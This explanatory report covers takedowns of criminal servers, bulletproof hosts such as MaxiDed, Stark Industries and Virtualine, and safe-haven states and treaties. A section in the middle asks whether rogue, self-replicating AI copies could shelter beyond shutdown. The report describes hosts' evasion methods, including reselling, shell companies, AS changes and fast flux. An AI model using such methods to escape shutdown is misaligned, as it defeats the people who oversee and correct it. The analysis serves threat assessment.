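# Safe-haven countries and bulletproof hosting: could rogue AI copies shelter where takedowns do not reach?

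## What is a takedown, and who can carry one out?

A takedown is any action that stops a server, a domain or a network from working. A hosting company can do this by closing a customer's account, police can do it by removing the machine, and a court can order either. A server is an ordinary computer that answers requests from other computers. It needs a building with electricity and cooling, an internet connection, a numerical address, usually a name that people can type, and somebody who pays the bills. Several companies, often in several countries, supply these services, and each has some power to withdraw them. Criminals who want to stay online therefore look for suppliers who will not use that power, or for places where nobody can make them use it.

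Suppose a fraudster puts a copy of a bank's login page on a rented server to collect passwords. The bank's security staff find the page and send an abuse report, a complaint to a hosting or network company that a customer is using its service for harm. Anyone can send one, and it has no more force than any other complaint. Companies act on abuse reports because their terms of service forbid fraud, because bad customers damage their standing with other networks, and because in some countries they can become liable for illegal content they know about and leave in place.

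### The companies around the machine

The fraudster, as the customer, could delete the page in seconds but doesn't want to. Sometimes, though, criminals break into a server that an honest firm rents, and then contacting the firm is the quickest way to get the page removed.

Many customers rent from a reseller, a business that leases capacity from a larger hosting company and rents it out in smaller pieces. The reseller and the hosting company can each suspend the account under their own contracts. Suspension takes minutes, and the delay comes from waiting for somebody to read the abuse report, believe it and decide to act.

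Takedowns at this layer depend on the host's good faith. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's guide *Bulletproof hosting providers*, a legitimate host may carry criminal material without knowing it, but it answers complaints and is likely to cooperate with police. A bulletproof host knowingly rents to criminals and does not act in good faith on complaints or legal requests. Some avoid openly refusing a takedown request by demanding onerous paperwork before they will consider it, according to *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in five other countries. Increasingly, bulletproof hosts also resell capacity that they have leased or stolen from legitimate hosting companies, data centres and cloud services, whose staff may not know who the final customer is. If a host ignores the abuse report from the bank in the example,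 there may therefore be a larger company behind it that would act on the report.

The machine itself is in a data centre. Some hosts own the building, but many keep their own computers in rented racks. The data-centre operator can cut the power or disconnect the network cable if the host breaks its contract, and police with a warrant can seize the computer. A seized machine does not come back online, although its owner may have a copy of the contents elsewhere.

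### Networks, addresses and names

A server can be made unreachable without anyone touching it. The internet is a collection of separate networks. An autonomous system (AS) is a network with its own identifying number, and other networks can choose to connect to it or cut it off. A host reaches the rest of the internet through a larger network, its upstream provider. If the upstream provider stops carrying the host's traffic, the server keeps running but outsiders can no longer reach it by that route. The change takes minutes and doesn't require a judge, because it rests on a contract between the two companies.

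CISA and its partners warn that cutting off a whole autonomous system (AS) can disconnect legitimate customers, because criminals spread their servers over several systems and form only a small part of each. A host that loses its connections can also get a new AS number within two to five business days and move its addresses there. The agencies therefore advise internet providers to decide case by case whether to block an entire AS, a range of addresses or a single address.

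A server also depends on its IP address, the number other machines use to find it. Five regional registries record who holds which addresses, and RIPE NCC in Amsterdam covers Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. An older edition of its rules lists false information, a fraudulent request and a court order among the grounds for withdrawing addresses. Running a fraudulent website does not by itself fall under any of these. Police who want a registration changed need more than a voluntary request, which the registry refuses under its *Handling Requests for Information, Orders and Investigations from Law Enforcement Authorities* (2026). It acts only on a binding order under Dutch law or an order under the EU's new rules on electronic evidence, which deal with handing over and preserving data. Other foreign police must use mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure for one state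 to ask another to gather evidence or seize property. RIPE NCC also contests orders it considers unlawful and, unless the law forbids it, tells the member concerned. Withdrawing a registration does not disconnect a server until other networks stop carrying traffic to its address.

Commercial suppliers can move faster than the registry. IPv4, the older and still dominant kind of IP address, has run short, so new hosts commonly lease addresses from brokers, who can end the lease. In *Bulletproof Hosting*, an essay for the Spamhaus Project, Arnold (2026) identifies these brokers and the network carriers as the best targets for pressure, because a host needs them, can hardly replace them itself, and has a limited number to choose from. Founding a company and registering an AS are fairly easy by comparison. Spamhaus publishes blocklists of abusive networks, and when a broker or carrier keeps serving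 bulletproof hosts, it adds the supplier's own networks to its blocklist. Arnold reports that even stubborn suppliers eventually give in, though the work is tedious. Spamhaus is describing its own method and gives no figures, but the reasoning about scarcity does not depend on the success rate.

The last technical layer is the domain name. The fraudster has probably bought one that resembles the bank's from a registrar, a company that sells domain names to the public. A separate organisation, the domain registry, runs each ending such as .com or .top. Either the registrar or the registry can disable the name. Since April 2024, contracts with ICANN, which coordinates the domain system, have required registrars to act promptly once they have actionable evidence of phishing or malware, and ICANN (2026) counts suspending the domain as an appropriate response.

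Takedown speed is also best measured for domains. The DNS Research Federation tracked about 10,000 phishing and malware reports a day from September 2024 to May 2025. The share of reported domains that a registrar or domain registry disabled within 24 hours rose from 13% to 20%, and the share disabled within seven days rose from 20% to about 55%. When registrars and registries did act, they took about nine days on average. The NetBeacon Institute, which also studies domain abuse, puts the share at 80 to 90%, but over 30 days and apparently including action by hosting companies. Phishing attacks often end within a day, so many of these takedowns come after the damage is done. Enforcement is also limited. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) lists 463 investigations under the new duties and four formal notices of breach between April 2024 and December 2025.

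Disabling a domain does not shut down the server. The fraudster can buy another domain and point it at the same machine, and software that already has the IP address can connect without a domain.

Banks and card companies can also cut off a server, because the customer has to pay the host and the host has to pay its suppliers. Either kind of company can close an account under its own terms, and the server goes offline when the next payment is missed. Criminal hosts prepare for this by accepting cryptocurrency. A sample advertisement reproduced by the Australian Signals Directorate offers payment in Bitcoin, Tether, Ethereum and Litecoin. Bitcoin has no issuing company that could refuse a transfer, but Tether's issuer can freeze coins, and exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money can turn customers away.

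### When nobody acts voluntarily

If the companies will not help, the authorities can force them. In a court-ordered seizure, a judge authorises police to take a server, copy its contents or take control of a domain name, but the judge's authority ends at the border. Once the judge has signed the order, police who know the address can act the same day, though the investigation behind it may have taken months.

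Sanctions work through a host's suppliers. A government names the host, forbids people and companies under its jurisdiction to deal with it, and freezes any of its assets they hold. The host may stay online after the ban takes effect. It loses its server only if its data centre, upstream provider or payment service is covered by the ban and obeys. Suppliers outside that jurisdiction may continue to serve the host unless they fear losing their own access to banks and customers.

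The regular route to a server in another country is mutual legal assistance. UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, says the treaties behind it list the crimes they cover and the kind of help each country will give. A prosecutor drafts a request, and usually a central office such as a justice ministry passes it to its counterpart abroad. Officials there check the request against their own law, and local police then carry it out. Officers from the requesting state do not enter the machine themselves. Article 31 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty, lets one state ask another to search, seize and disclose stored computer data.

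The procedure is slow. The committee that oversees the convention assessed it in 2013 and 2014 and found response times of six to 24 months, according to *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, a summary by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis. Those figures are old, but delays remain a common complaint. In a survey for the *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), by Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and prosecutors, 73% of the responding judicial authorities named the length of the procedure among their main problems with states outside the EU, and 38% named late replies in urgent cases. Only 63 authorities answered, though they covered all 27 member states. The questions dealt with obtaining evidence, but a request to shut something down would go through the same procedure.

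Police avoid mutual legal assistance when they can. In a separate Europol survey for the same report, 57% of the 197 EU officers who answered said they relied mostly on direct requests to companies, against 14% for mutual legal assistance. Some had obtained copies of whole servers by writing to companies outside the EU, in cases where one officer thought the treaty route would have been useless. The EU's new rules on electronic evidence, due to apply from August 2026, give companies ten days to hand over data, or eight hours in an emergency. The rules apply to companies that offer services in the EU, and they do not cover switching a server off.

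### Three obstacles

Takedowns fail for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

**The host refuses.** Bulletproof hosts sell this refusal as a service, but the Australian Signals Directorate calls the term "bulletproof" pure marketing, since these companies are as open to disruption as any other host. They still need a data centre, IP addresses and an internet connection. If the machine is in a country with cooperative police, a judge there can order its seizure even if the host objects.

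A safe haven is a country whose authorities will not, or cannot, act on foreign requests against people or servers on its territory. A country may have no wish to protect anyone but lack the relevant law or trained staff. In either case, a foreign prosecutor's request does not lead to a seizure. Voluntary takedowns remain possible, because an honest host in such a country can still close an account, and upstream providers elsewhere can still refuse to carry a host's traffic. Takedowns are hardest when both the host and the state refuse to act.

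**Investigators may not know where the server is.** The address the bank's staff can see may belong to an intermediary. Arnold describes bulletproof hosts that try to hide their data centre behind remote protection services, which receive traffic on their own network, filter out attacks and pass the rest to a machine somewhere else. The hosts also avoid using a data centre's own internet connection, because it often reveals the location. Until investigators find the building, even a willing judge can't name the premises in a warrant, and a prosecutor may not know which country to ask for help. The intermediary can still cut off its service, but the machine keeps running and the host can move it behind another intermediary.

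### From criminal servers to AI systems

All of these takedown procedures assume that a person somewhere wants the server to run, but an AI system could in principle run without such a person. A trained AI model consists of its weights, a file of numbers, and anyone who has that file can run a copy on suitable hardware. A rogue AI copy is a running copy of an AI system that no person or company controls or can switch off at will. This definition excludes a stolen model that a criminal gang runs and can stop, and a system that misbehaves inside its developer's own data centre while the developer can still turn it off. Researchers have tested whether AI agents can self-replicate, which means installing a working copy of a model and its software on another machine.

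Unless it used someone else's machines, a rogue copy would need hardware in a building, electricity, an internet connection and a way to pay, just as a fraudster does. It could probably do without a domain name, because it has no victims to lure to a website, so domain takedowns, which are the easiest to measure, might matter least. Because the weights are a file that can be copied, seizing one server would leave copies on other servers running.

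Could rogue AI copies shelter where criminal servers have, with hosts or in states that refuse takedown requests, or in locations that nobody knows? If so, would reaching them require a cross-border shutdown, which means remotely disabling software or a server in another country without that country's consent?

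## How do bulletproof hosts and uncooperative countries keep criminal servers online?

In the mid-2000s, bulletproof hosts mostly ran their own networks. The Russian Business Network and McColo, two of the best known, kept criminal customers on addresses they controlled, so spam servers and phishing pages were concentrated in one place. Researchers could identify the autonomous system (AS) with an unusual share of the abuse, and other networks could then treat that whole AS as hostile. The next generation of hosts gave up their own networks and instead rented servers from ordinary companies, then rented them on to criminals, as Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) describe in *Platforms in Everything*. This mixed the abuse with the traffic of honest customers until detection systems no longer noticed it.

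Some bulletproof hosts rent a few machines from each of many legitimate companies. If one company acts on an abuse report and closes the host's account, the host moves its criminal customer to a machine at another company, and the customer is soon back online.

### How the hosts avoid being cut off

Legitimate companies would refuse many of these customers if they knew who they were, so some hosts lie about their identity. In July 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned the Ukrainian administrator of First VPN, a service that hid the origin of ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. The Hacker News reported that, according to the Treasury, he bought servers under two invented names from companies that might otherwise have turned him away because of earlier complaints.

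Others use a shell company, a registered firm that does little business of its own and conceals the people behind it. When one company attracts too much attention, the owners can move the servers and addresses to another. According to the cybercrime news site KrebsOnSecurity, the people behind the host Stark Industries did this after the EU sanctioned them in 2025.

According to joint guidance that CISA and its partners published in November 2025, bulletproof hosts use temporary email accounts to answer abuse reports and cycle through addresses and phone numbers that can receive messages but not send them. The agencies therefore recommend that internet providers make new customers send a code back, instead of only typing one in. They also suggest asking for proof of identity, company details and a one-cent bank payment. The guidance does not require providers to take these steps.

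Hosts can also change their AS number, the label that identifies their network, to defeat filters that relied on the old one. Fast flux similarly evades filters by pointing a domain name to a changing set of relay machines, often cheap rented ones, which pass visitors on to the real server.

Payment is the remaining place where a host might have to identify itself or its customers, and cryptocurrency makes that easier to avoid. Outsiders find it hard to judge how much this matters, as they do with nearly everything else about these businesses. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, notes that nobody has a verified list of bulletproof hosts, so investigators infer which hosts are bulletproof from several uncertain signals. The best evidence comes from a host whose records the police seized.

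### The accounts of MaxiDed

In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, a hosting company, and arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator. Dutch investigators rebuilt the company's internal database, which covered orders, prices, payments and servers from January 2011 to the day of the takedown, and gave Noroozian and colleagues access to it. The researchers compared the data with a police wiretap that had run for more than two years and found the two consistent. A smaller comparison, with ten days of records from a payment company, matched only 17 of 31 transactions, so individual entries are less certain than the data as a whole.

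When it was taken down, MaxiDed was offering 2,921 server packages that explicitly allowed abuse, while the largest of five other hosts studied earlier offered 55. It ran a marketplace and had no AS or IP addresses of its own. Fourteen outside merchants found servers at legitimate hosting companies, often by copying offers from the companies' auction pages, and listed them on MaxiDed's site at a higher price. For each package, the merchant chose which of twelve kinds of abuse to allow, from sharing pirated files to sending traffic with a forged source address, a method used in attacks that flood a target with data. The customer saw only MaxiDed's name. After the customer paid, the merchant rented the server and MaxiDed kept 20% of the sale.

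This arrangement spread the risk. The merchants dealt with the legitimate companies, and MaxiDed dealt with the customers, who paid in advance and got no refund if a company closed their server. Customers therefore rented for shorter periods when they planned something riskier. The median rental was 92 days for servers that allowed only file sharing and similar uses, and 31 days for those that allowed forged source addresses. A customer who lost a server could buy another, or pay MaxiDed to move the files and reinstall the software.

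MaxiDed's staff knew that customers were using its servers for crime. One customer asked them to reinstall a server because he had been running a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) from it and thought it might be causing complaints. They did so within minutes. Another customer had to pay a $300 "abuse fee" to get back a server that had gone offline after abuse reports.

The five main merchants sold servers from 394 legitimate companies. Fifteen of these companies supplied half of the servers sold for abuse, but if they had come under pressure, the merchants could have turned to hundreds of others. The companies also had little chance of recognising MaxiDed. The researchers checked the public registration records for ten servers at each of 22 reputable suppliers. Only 24% of the records showed that the supplier had passed the server's address on to anyone, and none named MaxiDed. A detection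 method that looks for suspicious resellers in those records would have missed most of the business.

Of roughly 14,300 servers, only about one in five went offline early because of abuse complaints, and the share was no higher than 23% for any category of abuse. In 2017, the most successful of the five blocklists with data for that year flagged 40 of the 906 IP addresses that MaxiDed's customers used. Some of the servers were probably doing nothing worth reporting, and much of the abuse was piracy or pornography, which brings fewer complaints than a fake bank page. Even so, most of the servers were in legitimate companies' data centres and ran until the rental ended.

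Servers that allowed criminal use were cheap. The median price of a physical server was $146 a month if abuse was allowed and $95 if it was not. For a virtual server, a share of a machine that behaves like a separate computer, the figures were $35 and $25. Only the riskiest packages cost much more, about three and a half times the ordinary price. The merchants offered far more servers than customers wanted, and about 80% of the packages that allowed abuse never sold.

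MaxiDed had 6,782 paying customers over seven years, and about two-thirds of them bought a package that allowed abuse. It took in $3.4 million and made a profit of about $280,000 before the costs of staff, offices and equipment. It lost money in 2017 and 2018, partly because its owners never paid a bill of about $399,000 for their own file-sharing site, DepFile, which distributed child sexual abuse material among other things. DepFile made a profit of about $4.4 million, and Noroozian and colleagues speculate that MaxiDed was worth more to its owners as a source of cheap servers than as a business.

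The accounts also show that MaxiDed accepted 23 payment methods at one time or another. WebMoney, an online payment service, brought in $1.49 million and Bitcoin $1.32 million. PayPal became hard to use in 2015, and MaxiDed dropped it in early 2018, shortly after adding eight more cryptocurrencies. The researchers think cutting off WebMoney could have hurt the company badly in its early years, but that the move to cryptocurrency made this much less promising.

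Noroozian and colleagues conclude that even a modest rise in costs could ruin a business with margins as thin as MaxiDed's. That is plausible for MaxiDed, but it is one company, and its records stop in 2018. Its prices are also a poor guide to those of hosts that own their equipment and promise to resist the police, because MaxiDed offered little resistance. They suggest replacing the term "bulletproof" with "agile abuse enablers" for such companies, since they sell quick replacements for servers that are shut down.

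### The owner's country and the machine's country

MaxiDed's owners registered the company in Dominica, a Caribbean island state. Most of the servers they sold for abuse were in Moldova, followed by Russia, the United States, Ukraine and the Netherlands. Only Russia is outside the Budapest Convention, so a foreign prosecutor could have asked the other four countries for help under a common treaty. Before the takedown, one of the researchers asked in the company's live chat for servers to host malware and a botnet, and was offered machines in a single country. When he asked for servers in the US or the EU, he got several links to those too.

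CyberBunker, another well-known bulletproof host, operated in Germany. Prosecutors in Koblenz charged eight suspects over it in 2020, according to an indictment notice cited in *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021), a study of the host's domains and traffic.

A court can usually order a server seized only if the machine is in its jurisdiction, and the owner can replace a seized server unless police can arrest them where they live. If a host's owner lives in Russia and its servers are in the Netherlands, Dutch police can seize any of the servers, but the host can stay in business. If the owner lives in the Netherlands and the servers are in Russia, police can arrest the owner, but the machines may keep running until somebody stops paying for them. The phrase "hosted in a safe haven" is often used without distinguishing these cases, but it fits best when the owner, the machine and the data centre are all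 in the same uncooperative country.

Even then, the host works within limits that the local state sets. One MaxiDed package, for a server in Saudi Arabia, allowed pornography and spamming tools but banned child abuse images and "anti-government sites".

### Countries that cannot help and countries that will not

The Australian Signals Directorate notes that bulletproof hosts often use countries where formal measures against cybercrime are lenient or do not exist. Some of these countries lack the means to help, in some cases because they do not control the territory where the server is located. Others have capable police and a working cybercrime law but do not answer foreign requests.

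Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a state is unable or unwilling to act against cybercriminals. One useful test is how it acts when its own interests are at stake. In September 2024 US and European authorities seized servers and cryptocurrency belonging to Cryptex and two related Russian services, which the US accused of laundering more than a billion dollars. About a week later Russia's Investigative Committee, a federal agency that handles serious crime, announced its own case, claiming nearly 100 arrests and the seizure of roubles worth $16 million. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, argues that the Russian authorities must have been watching the services already, because an operation across several regions takes more than a week to prepare. That inference is reasonable, and Russia can plainly act quickly against cybercriminals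 when it chooses to.

Other countries can help a government that lacks the means to cooperate by providing training, equipment and model laws. These are of no use with one that has decided not to cooperate, and the only thing likely to work is giving it a reason to change its mind.

### The bargain attributed to Russia

Many Western officials and researchers believe that Russian cybercriminals leave Russian targets alone and do favours for the security services when asked, and that in return the authorities do not prosecute them or help foreign police. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant* (2021) sorts these relationships into direct ties to the security services, looser affiliations, and tacit agreements in which officials look away.

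Ransomware gangs commonly recruit outside partners to carry out attacks, and their rules forbid attacking the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics that includes Russia. Since May 2024, Recorded Future has also seen gangs forbid attacks on the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. These rules fit the bargain well, but they could also exist simply because a criminal living in Russia has good reason not to rob people whose complaints go to the Russian police.

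The evidence for favours is more specific but less reliable. It comes largely from leaked chats of Conti and Trickbot, two closely linked criminal groups. In one, a senior member provides a list for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, to review. Elsewhere he appears to know that contacts in the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, want information about COVID-19, and it is unclear whether he was their informant or was bribing them. Conti is also said to have targeted the investigative group Bellingcat for the FSB, the domestic security service. Recorded Future itself calls some of this anecdotal, and criminals have an incentive to exaggerate their connections to one another. Governments have since made similar accusations. Britain said when it announced sanctions in July 2026 that the cyber division of a GRU unit had worked with cybercriminals to recruit hackers from Russian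 universities, though sanctions announcements include little of the evidence behind them.

German police named Vitalii Kovalev as the leader of Trickbot and Conti, and he went on the EU's Most Wanted list in May 2025. By that autumn, Recorded Future had found no action against him by the Russian authorities.

Russia does arrest cybercriminals, which counts against the strongest version of the theory. Besides the Cryptex case, it moved against executives linked to Aeza, a bulletproof host, and Conti members have spent short periods in custody. Recorded Future reads these cases as a managed market, in which the state sacrifices people of little use to it and protects those who supply intelligence. This reading is hard to test, because almost any arrest or failure to arrest can be explained by how useful the person was to the state. Bribery and rivalry between agencies could produce much the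 same pattern without any policy from the top, and Recorded Future concedes that both play a part. Conti members described the intelligence services as neutral or sympathetic and the police as closer to the Americans.

The evidence therefore supports widespread tolerance more firmly than a deliberate bargain with known terms. Protection looks weak for hosts in particular. Recorded Future places hosting companies and payment services among the businesses Russia is most likely to give up under pressure, because they have less to offer the intelligence services than data-stealing gangs do. The case of Media Land, the best-documented Russian host, only partly supports this.

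### Media Land

Media Land belongs to Alexander Volosovik, a Russian better known online as Yalishanda. By 2019 he had been renting servers to phishing sites, criminal forums and malware distributors for at least a decade, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2019). Britain's National Crime Agency, in *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025), lists the ransomware gangs LockBit and Black Basta among his customers. The Australian Federal Police, in *AFP supports government sanctions on two dark web services and their operators* (2025), accuses his companies of deliberately avoiding or ignoring takedown requests from foreign police and governments.

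The security company Intel 471 wrote in *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) that it had known Volosovik's real name since 2017. US prosecutors obtained an indictment in 2024 but kept it secret until July 2026. It charges Volosovik and two associates over attacks that affected victims in 21 US states and cost them $62 million. In the meantime he kept running the service from Russia, and in November 2025 the US, Britain and Australia sanctioned him and his companies. The Record reported that one of those companies was called Data Center Kirishi, which suggests that the group had its own premises and did not depend entirely on foreign landlords.

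His fast-flux service, by contrast, relied on rented machines. In April 2026 Intel 471 followed 2,240 customer domains that pointed to 179 relay addresses at 19 hosting companies. One Russian company, Sprinthost, supplied 29 of the relays, while some of the others supplied just one. So the host had its base in a country that would not act against it, and it could replace the relays in front of that base one at a time.

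Late that month the service went down and Volosovik disappeared from the criminal forums. A Russian court record dated 30 April at least partly explains this. It concerns his appeal against house arrest, which a Moscow court had ordered in a case about illegal payment instruments and related financial fraud. As Intel 471 describes them, the charges do not include the ransomware attacks that other governments had complained about. The arrest came five months after the sanctions, but no public evidence links the two. Russian authorities could reach him all along, and when they did act it was in a domestic case.

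Many of the servers stayed online after his arrest. In June 2026, 1,439 of the 2,240 domains were still active, and 1,156 of those still pointed to his known machines. Intel 471 suggests that another person may have been maintaining part of the service, or that customers may have kept using servers that were already set up, with no operator involved. Some customers had moved their domains to large legitimate companies, including 84 domains that went to Cloudflare, a US firm that many ordinary websites use for protection. Former associates were also advertising replacement services. One, an alleged reseller for Volosovik, charged $80 per domain.

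### When protection ends

The arrests of REvil members in January 2022 are the clearest case of Russia withdrawing protection from a major ransomware gang. REvil had attacked companies around the world, and the United States had pressed Russia to act. The two governments were cooperating to a limited degree after a 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the eastern US. The FSB detained 14 people and publicised the raids. The cooperation ended after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

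Accounts of the sentences conflict. Recorded Future reports that the courts gave the men suspended sentences, but it also dates the arrests to 2023, and the Russian press reported in October 2024 that four of them received prison terms of four and a half to six years. People often cite the suspended sentences as proof that the arrests were only for show. Either way, the gang's members had misjudged how safe they were, and a change in relations between two governments was enough to expose them to arrest.

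Foreign pressure has also had some effect on the scam compounds of Myanmar and Cambodia, guarded sites where criminal groups run online fraud, often with trafficked workers held by force. In late 2023 China, whose citizens were among both the victims and the captives, put heavy pressure on the authorities and militias along its border with Myanmar, and they handed over tens of thousands of suspects. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet connections to several places across its border with Myanmar, and militias there released thousands of workers. Cambodian police have announced raids since 2022, but many compounds have reopened or moved.

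China and Thailand controlled something the local authorities needed, while more distant countries did not. Both also had strong domestic reasons to use that control, since families were asking for the return of relatives. Servers rarely create that kind of pressure, because they hold nobody captive and the people they harm are usually scattered across many countries, each with a small part of the loss and little leverage over the host state. A few computers are also much easier to move than a compound full of workers.

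### What the cybercrime treaties require

Treaties are meant to make cooperation less dependent on pressure. The main one in force is the Budapest Convention, which had 82 parties in June 2026 according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Each party must criminalize a common list of acts, including breaking into computers, damaging data and computer fraud, and give its police the power to preserve, search and seize computer data. It must also help other parties as widely as possible and keep a contact point available around the clock.

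The convention deals mainly with collecting evidence, but it can also help take criminal material offline. Article 19 requires each country to let its authorities copy data on a computer they have searched, and remove it or make it inaccessible. A cooperative government that receives a foreign request under Article 31 therefore has the legal power to take the material down.

Under Article 27, a party to the convention can also refuse a request that concerns what it considers a political offence, or that it thinks would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. It can refuse on grounds in its own law too, and postpone its help if acting would interfere with an investigation at home. A country that will not extradite its own citizens must, if asked, put the case to its own prosecutors, but the convention does not oblige them to bring charges. Parties that disagree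 can go to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but only if both accept it.

Russia, Cambodia and Myanmar have never joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Russia instead led the campaign for a treaty negotiated through the United Nations, and the General Assembly adopted the resulting UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. The UN treaty has similar lists of crimes and police powers, and it also provides for sharing electronic evidence of any serious crime, defined as one punishable by at least four years in prison. It could do most to reduce the number of safe havens through the technical assistance it offers to countries that lack the means to investigate.

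The treaty lets a state refuse a request on familiar grounds. It may decline if it thinks helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests, or if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. It may also decline if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. This last exception protects dissidents, whom some of the treaty's supporters would call cybercriminals. But any list of exceptions broad enough to protect them also allows a government to protect a criminal it finds useful.

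The treaty is not yet in force. It needs 40 ratifications, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* recorded three by 29 September 2026, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam. About 95 states and other parties had signed, including Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Cambodia, but Myanmar and the United States had not. When the treaty opened for signature in October 2025, the State Department told The Record that it was still reviewing the text. The treaty is open for signature until 31 December 2026, according to UNODC.

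The first three countries to ratify the convention attached conditions. Viet Nam declared that the convention does not apply directly in its courts and that it will carry out the provisions on the basis of other cooperation agreements and reciprocity. It will use the convention as a basis for extradition only with countries that do the same. Qatar rejected three of the articles on crimes as contrary to Islamic law and its national values. All three countries also opted out of the clause that would let another state take a dispute over the convention to the International Court of Justice.

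## What happened when authorities moved against these hosts?

Governments are already acting against hosts that shelter criminals, without waiting for the UN treaty. Since 2025 they have imposed sanctions, seized domains and raided data centres, mostly in countries whose courts already cooperate. Public evidence is detailed enough to follow two of these cases, Stark Industries and Virtualine, step by step. For some older actions, against the host McColo and websites that sell attacks, researchers measured how long the effects lasted.

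### Stark Industries

Two Moldovan brothers, Iurie and Ivan Neculiti, founded Stark Industries Solutions in Britain on 10 February 2022, two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. According to Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025), Stark was largely a brand name, and its customers were in effect dealing with the brothers' other company, PQ.Hosting. Stark's servers soon became a base for NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that carries out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic from many machines.

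The EU sanctioned Stark and both brothers on 20 May 2025, but they had already moved much of the business. On 13 April most of Stark's Russian address blocks passed to UFO Hosting, a Moscow company founded that February. On 8 May the Moldovan service of Radio Free Europe reported, from a leaked EU document, that the brothers were on the draft sanctions list. Five days later a new Moldovan company, PQ Hosting Plus, appeared in RIPE NCC's records, and by 16 May it held Stark's AS number. On 29 May PQ.Hosting announced that it no longer existed and that a new business, THE.Hosting, had taken over its assets and services. WorkTitans, the Dutch company behind THE.Hosting, had its own AS number by 24 June.

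Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective". The leak gave the brothers twelve days' warning, but the April transfers suggest that they expected trouble before that. The EU also had not sanctioned MIRhosting, a provider based in the Netherlands that, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), was WorkTitans' only connection to the rest of the internet.

Two security companies tracked the move using decoy computers, which record attackers' scans of the internet for vulnerable machines. GreyNoise saw scanning from Stark's old AS drop sharply in late October 2025 and almost stop by 10 November, while scanning from the WorkTitans AS had been rising since late August. The two networks sent nearly identical kinds of scans. GreyNoise had also linked many VPN services, which hide the origin of their users' traffic, to the old network. It found 24 of them on the new network too, but did not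 find the other 11. It also found nine VPN services on the new network that it had not linked to the old one.

By November and December the WorkTitans network was sending more than two million scanning sessions a month to the other company's decoys, according to ELLIO's *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning*. Data reviewed by the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* showed that pro-Russian attackers used WorkTitans and MIRhosting more than any other networks against Danish government bodies in the week of Denmark's municipal elections that November.

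On 18 May 2026, almost a year after the sanctions, the Dutch financial crime service FIOD arrested two men, searched three businesses and two data centres, and seized more than 800 servers. FIOD did not name the companies in its statement. It alleged that part of the sanctioned company's infrastructure had moved to a new Dutch firm set up to evade the sanctions, according to The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations*. One suspect allegedly ran that firm, and the other's company allegedly connected it to the internet. Both are suspected of breaking sanctions law by making economic resources available to sanctioned parties. Prosecutors can bring that charge without showing that either man took part in a cyberattack.

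MIRhosting's founder, one of the two, denies wrongdoing. He told KrebsOnSecurity that the hardware and customers had passed to WorkTitans before the sanctions appeared and that the transfer was not meant to evade them. Public network records date the transfer of addresses and AS numbers but not of machines, so they cannot show whether he is right. In June MIRhosting published a review of its own data and said it showed no attack traffic leaving its network in October and November 2025. Nobody has independently verified the review, according to The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe*.

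After the raid, THE.Hosting told customers that the data on their servers was permanently lost. ELLIO expected the scanning to stop, but its decoys recorded about 20 scanning addresses on the day of the raid, 28 the next day and 32 the day after, which was a normal rate for that network. On 26 May the WorkTitans AS was still announcing to other networks that it could deliver traffic to 484 blocks of addresses. About a third of the ranges that ELLIO had seen in use over the previous 90 days had disappeared from the internet's routing tables, and none of those had reappeared under another AS number.

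MIRhosting says it paused its service to WorkTitans as a precaution. If the pause was already in force on 26 May, some other network must have been carrying the traffic. ELLIO does not explain how the scanning continued. A few dozen addresses show that some machines survived the raid, but they give little evidence of how much of the business did. ELLIO's measurements stop eight days after the raid, too early to show a recovery or a collapse.

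### Virtualine

Virtualine, which advertised on criminal forums and also traded under names such as Secury, Massgod and Omegatech, sold its customers the same kind of move that Stark's owners had made for themselves. In March 2026 it began offering an "additional protection plan" to customers worried about the police. If an official request arrived, Virtualine would move the customer's servers to a shell company with no apparent connection to it and switch them back on, according to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). The police would then have to start again with a different company. The plan works only if the police send a request first, so it does not protect customers against an unannounced raid on the data centre.

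Virtualine also ignored complaints from police in Germany, Canada and Australia, and from a US child protection organisation, about a forum that sold intimate images, including images of children. Virtualine's own rules banned such material. Prosecutors allege that instead of removing the site, the company helped the forum's operators build a second one.

US authorities announced on 27 October 2026 that they had seized the domain virtualine.net. Dutch police seized dozens of physical servers from a data centre in Limburg, which took hundreds of virtual servers offline, and obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*. The FBI and German police seized cryptocurrency. The Justice Department named no operators and announced no charges, as Martin (2026) notes in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused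 of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*.

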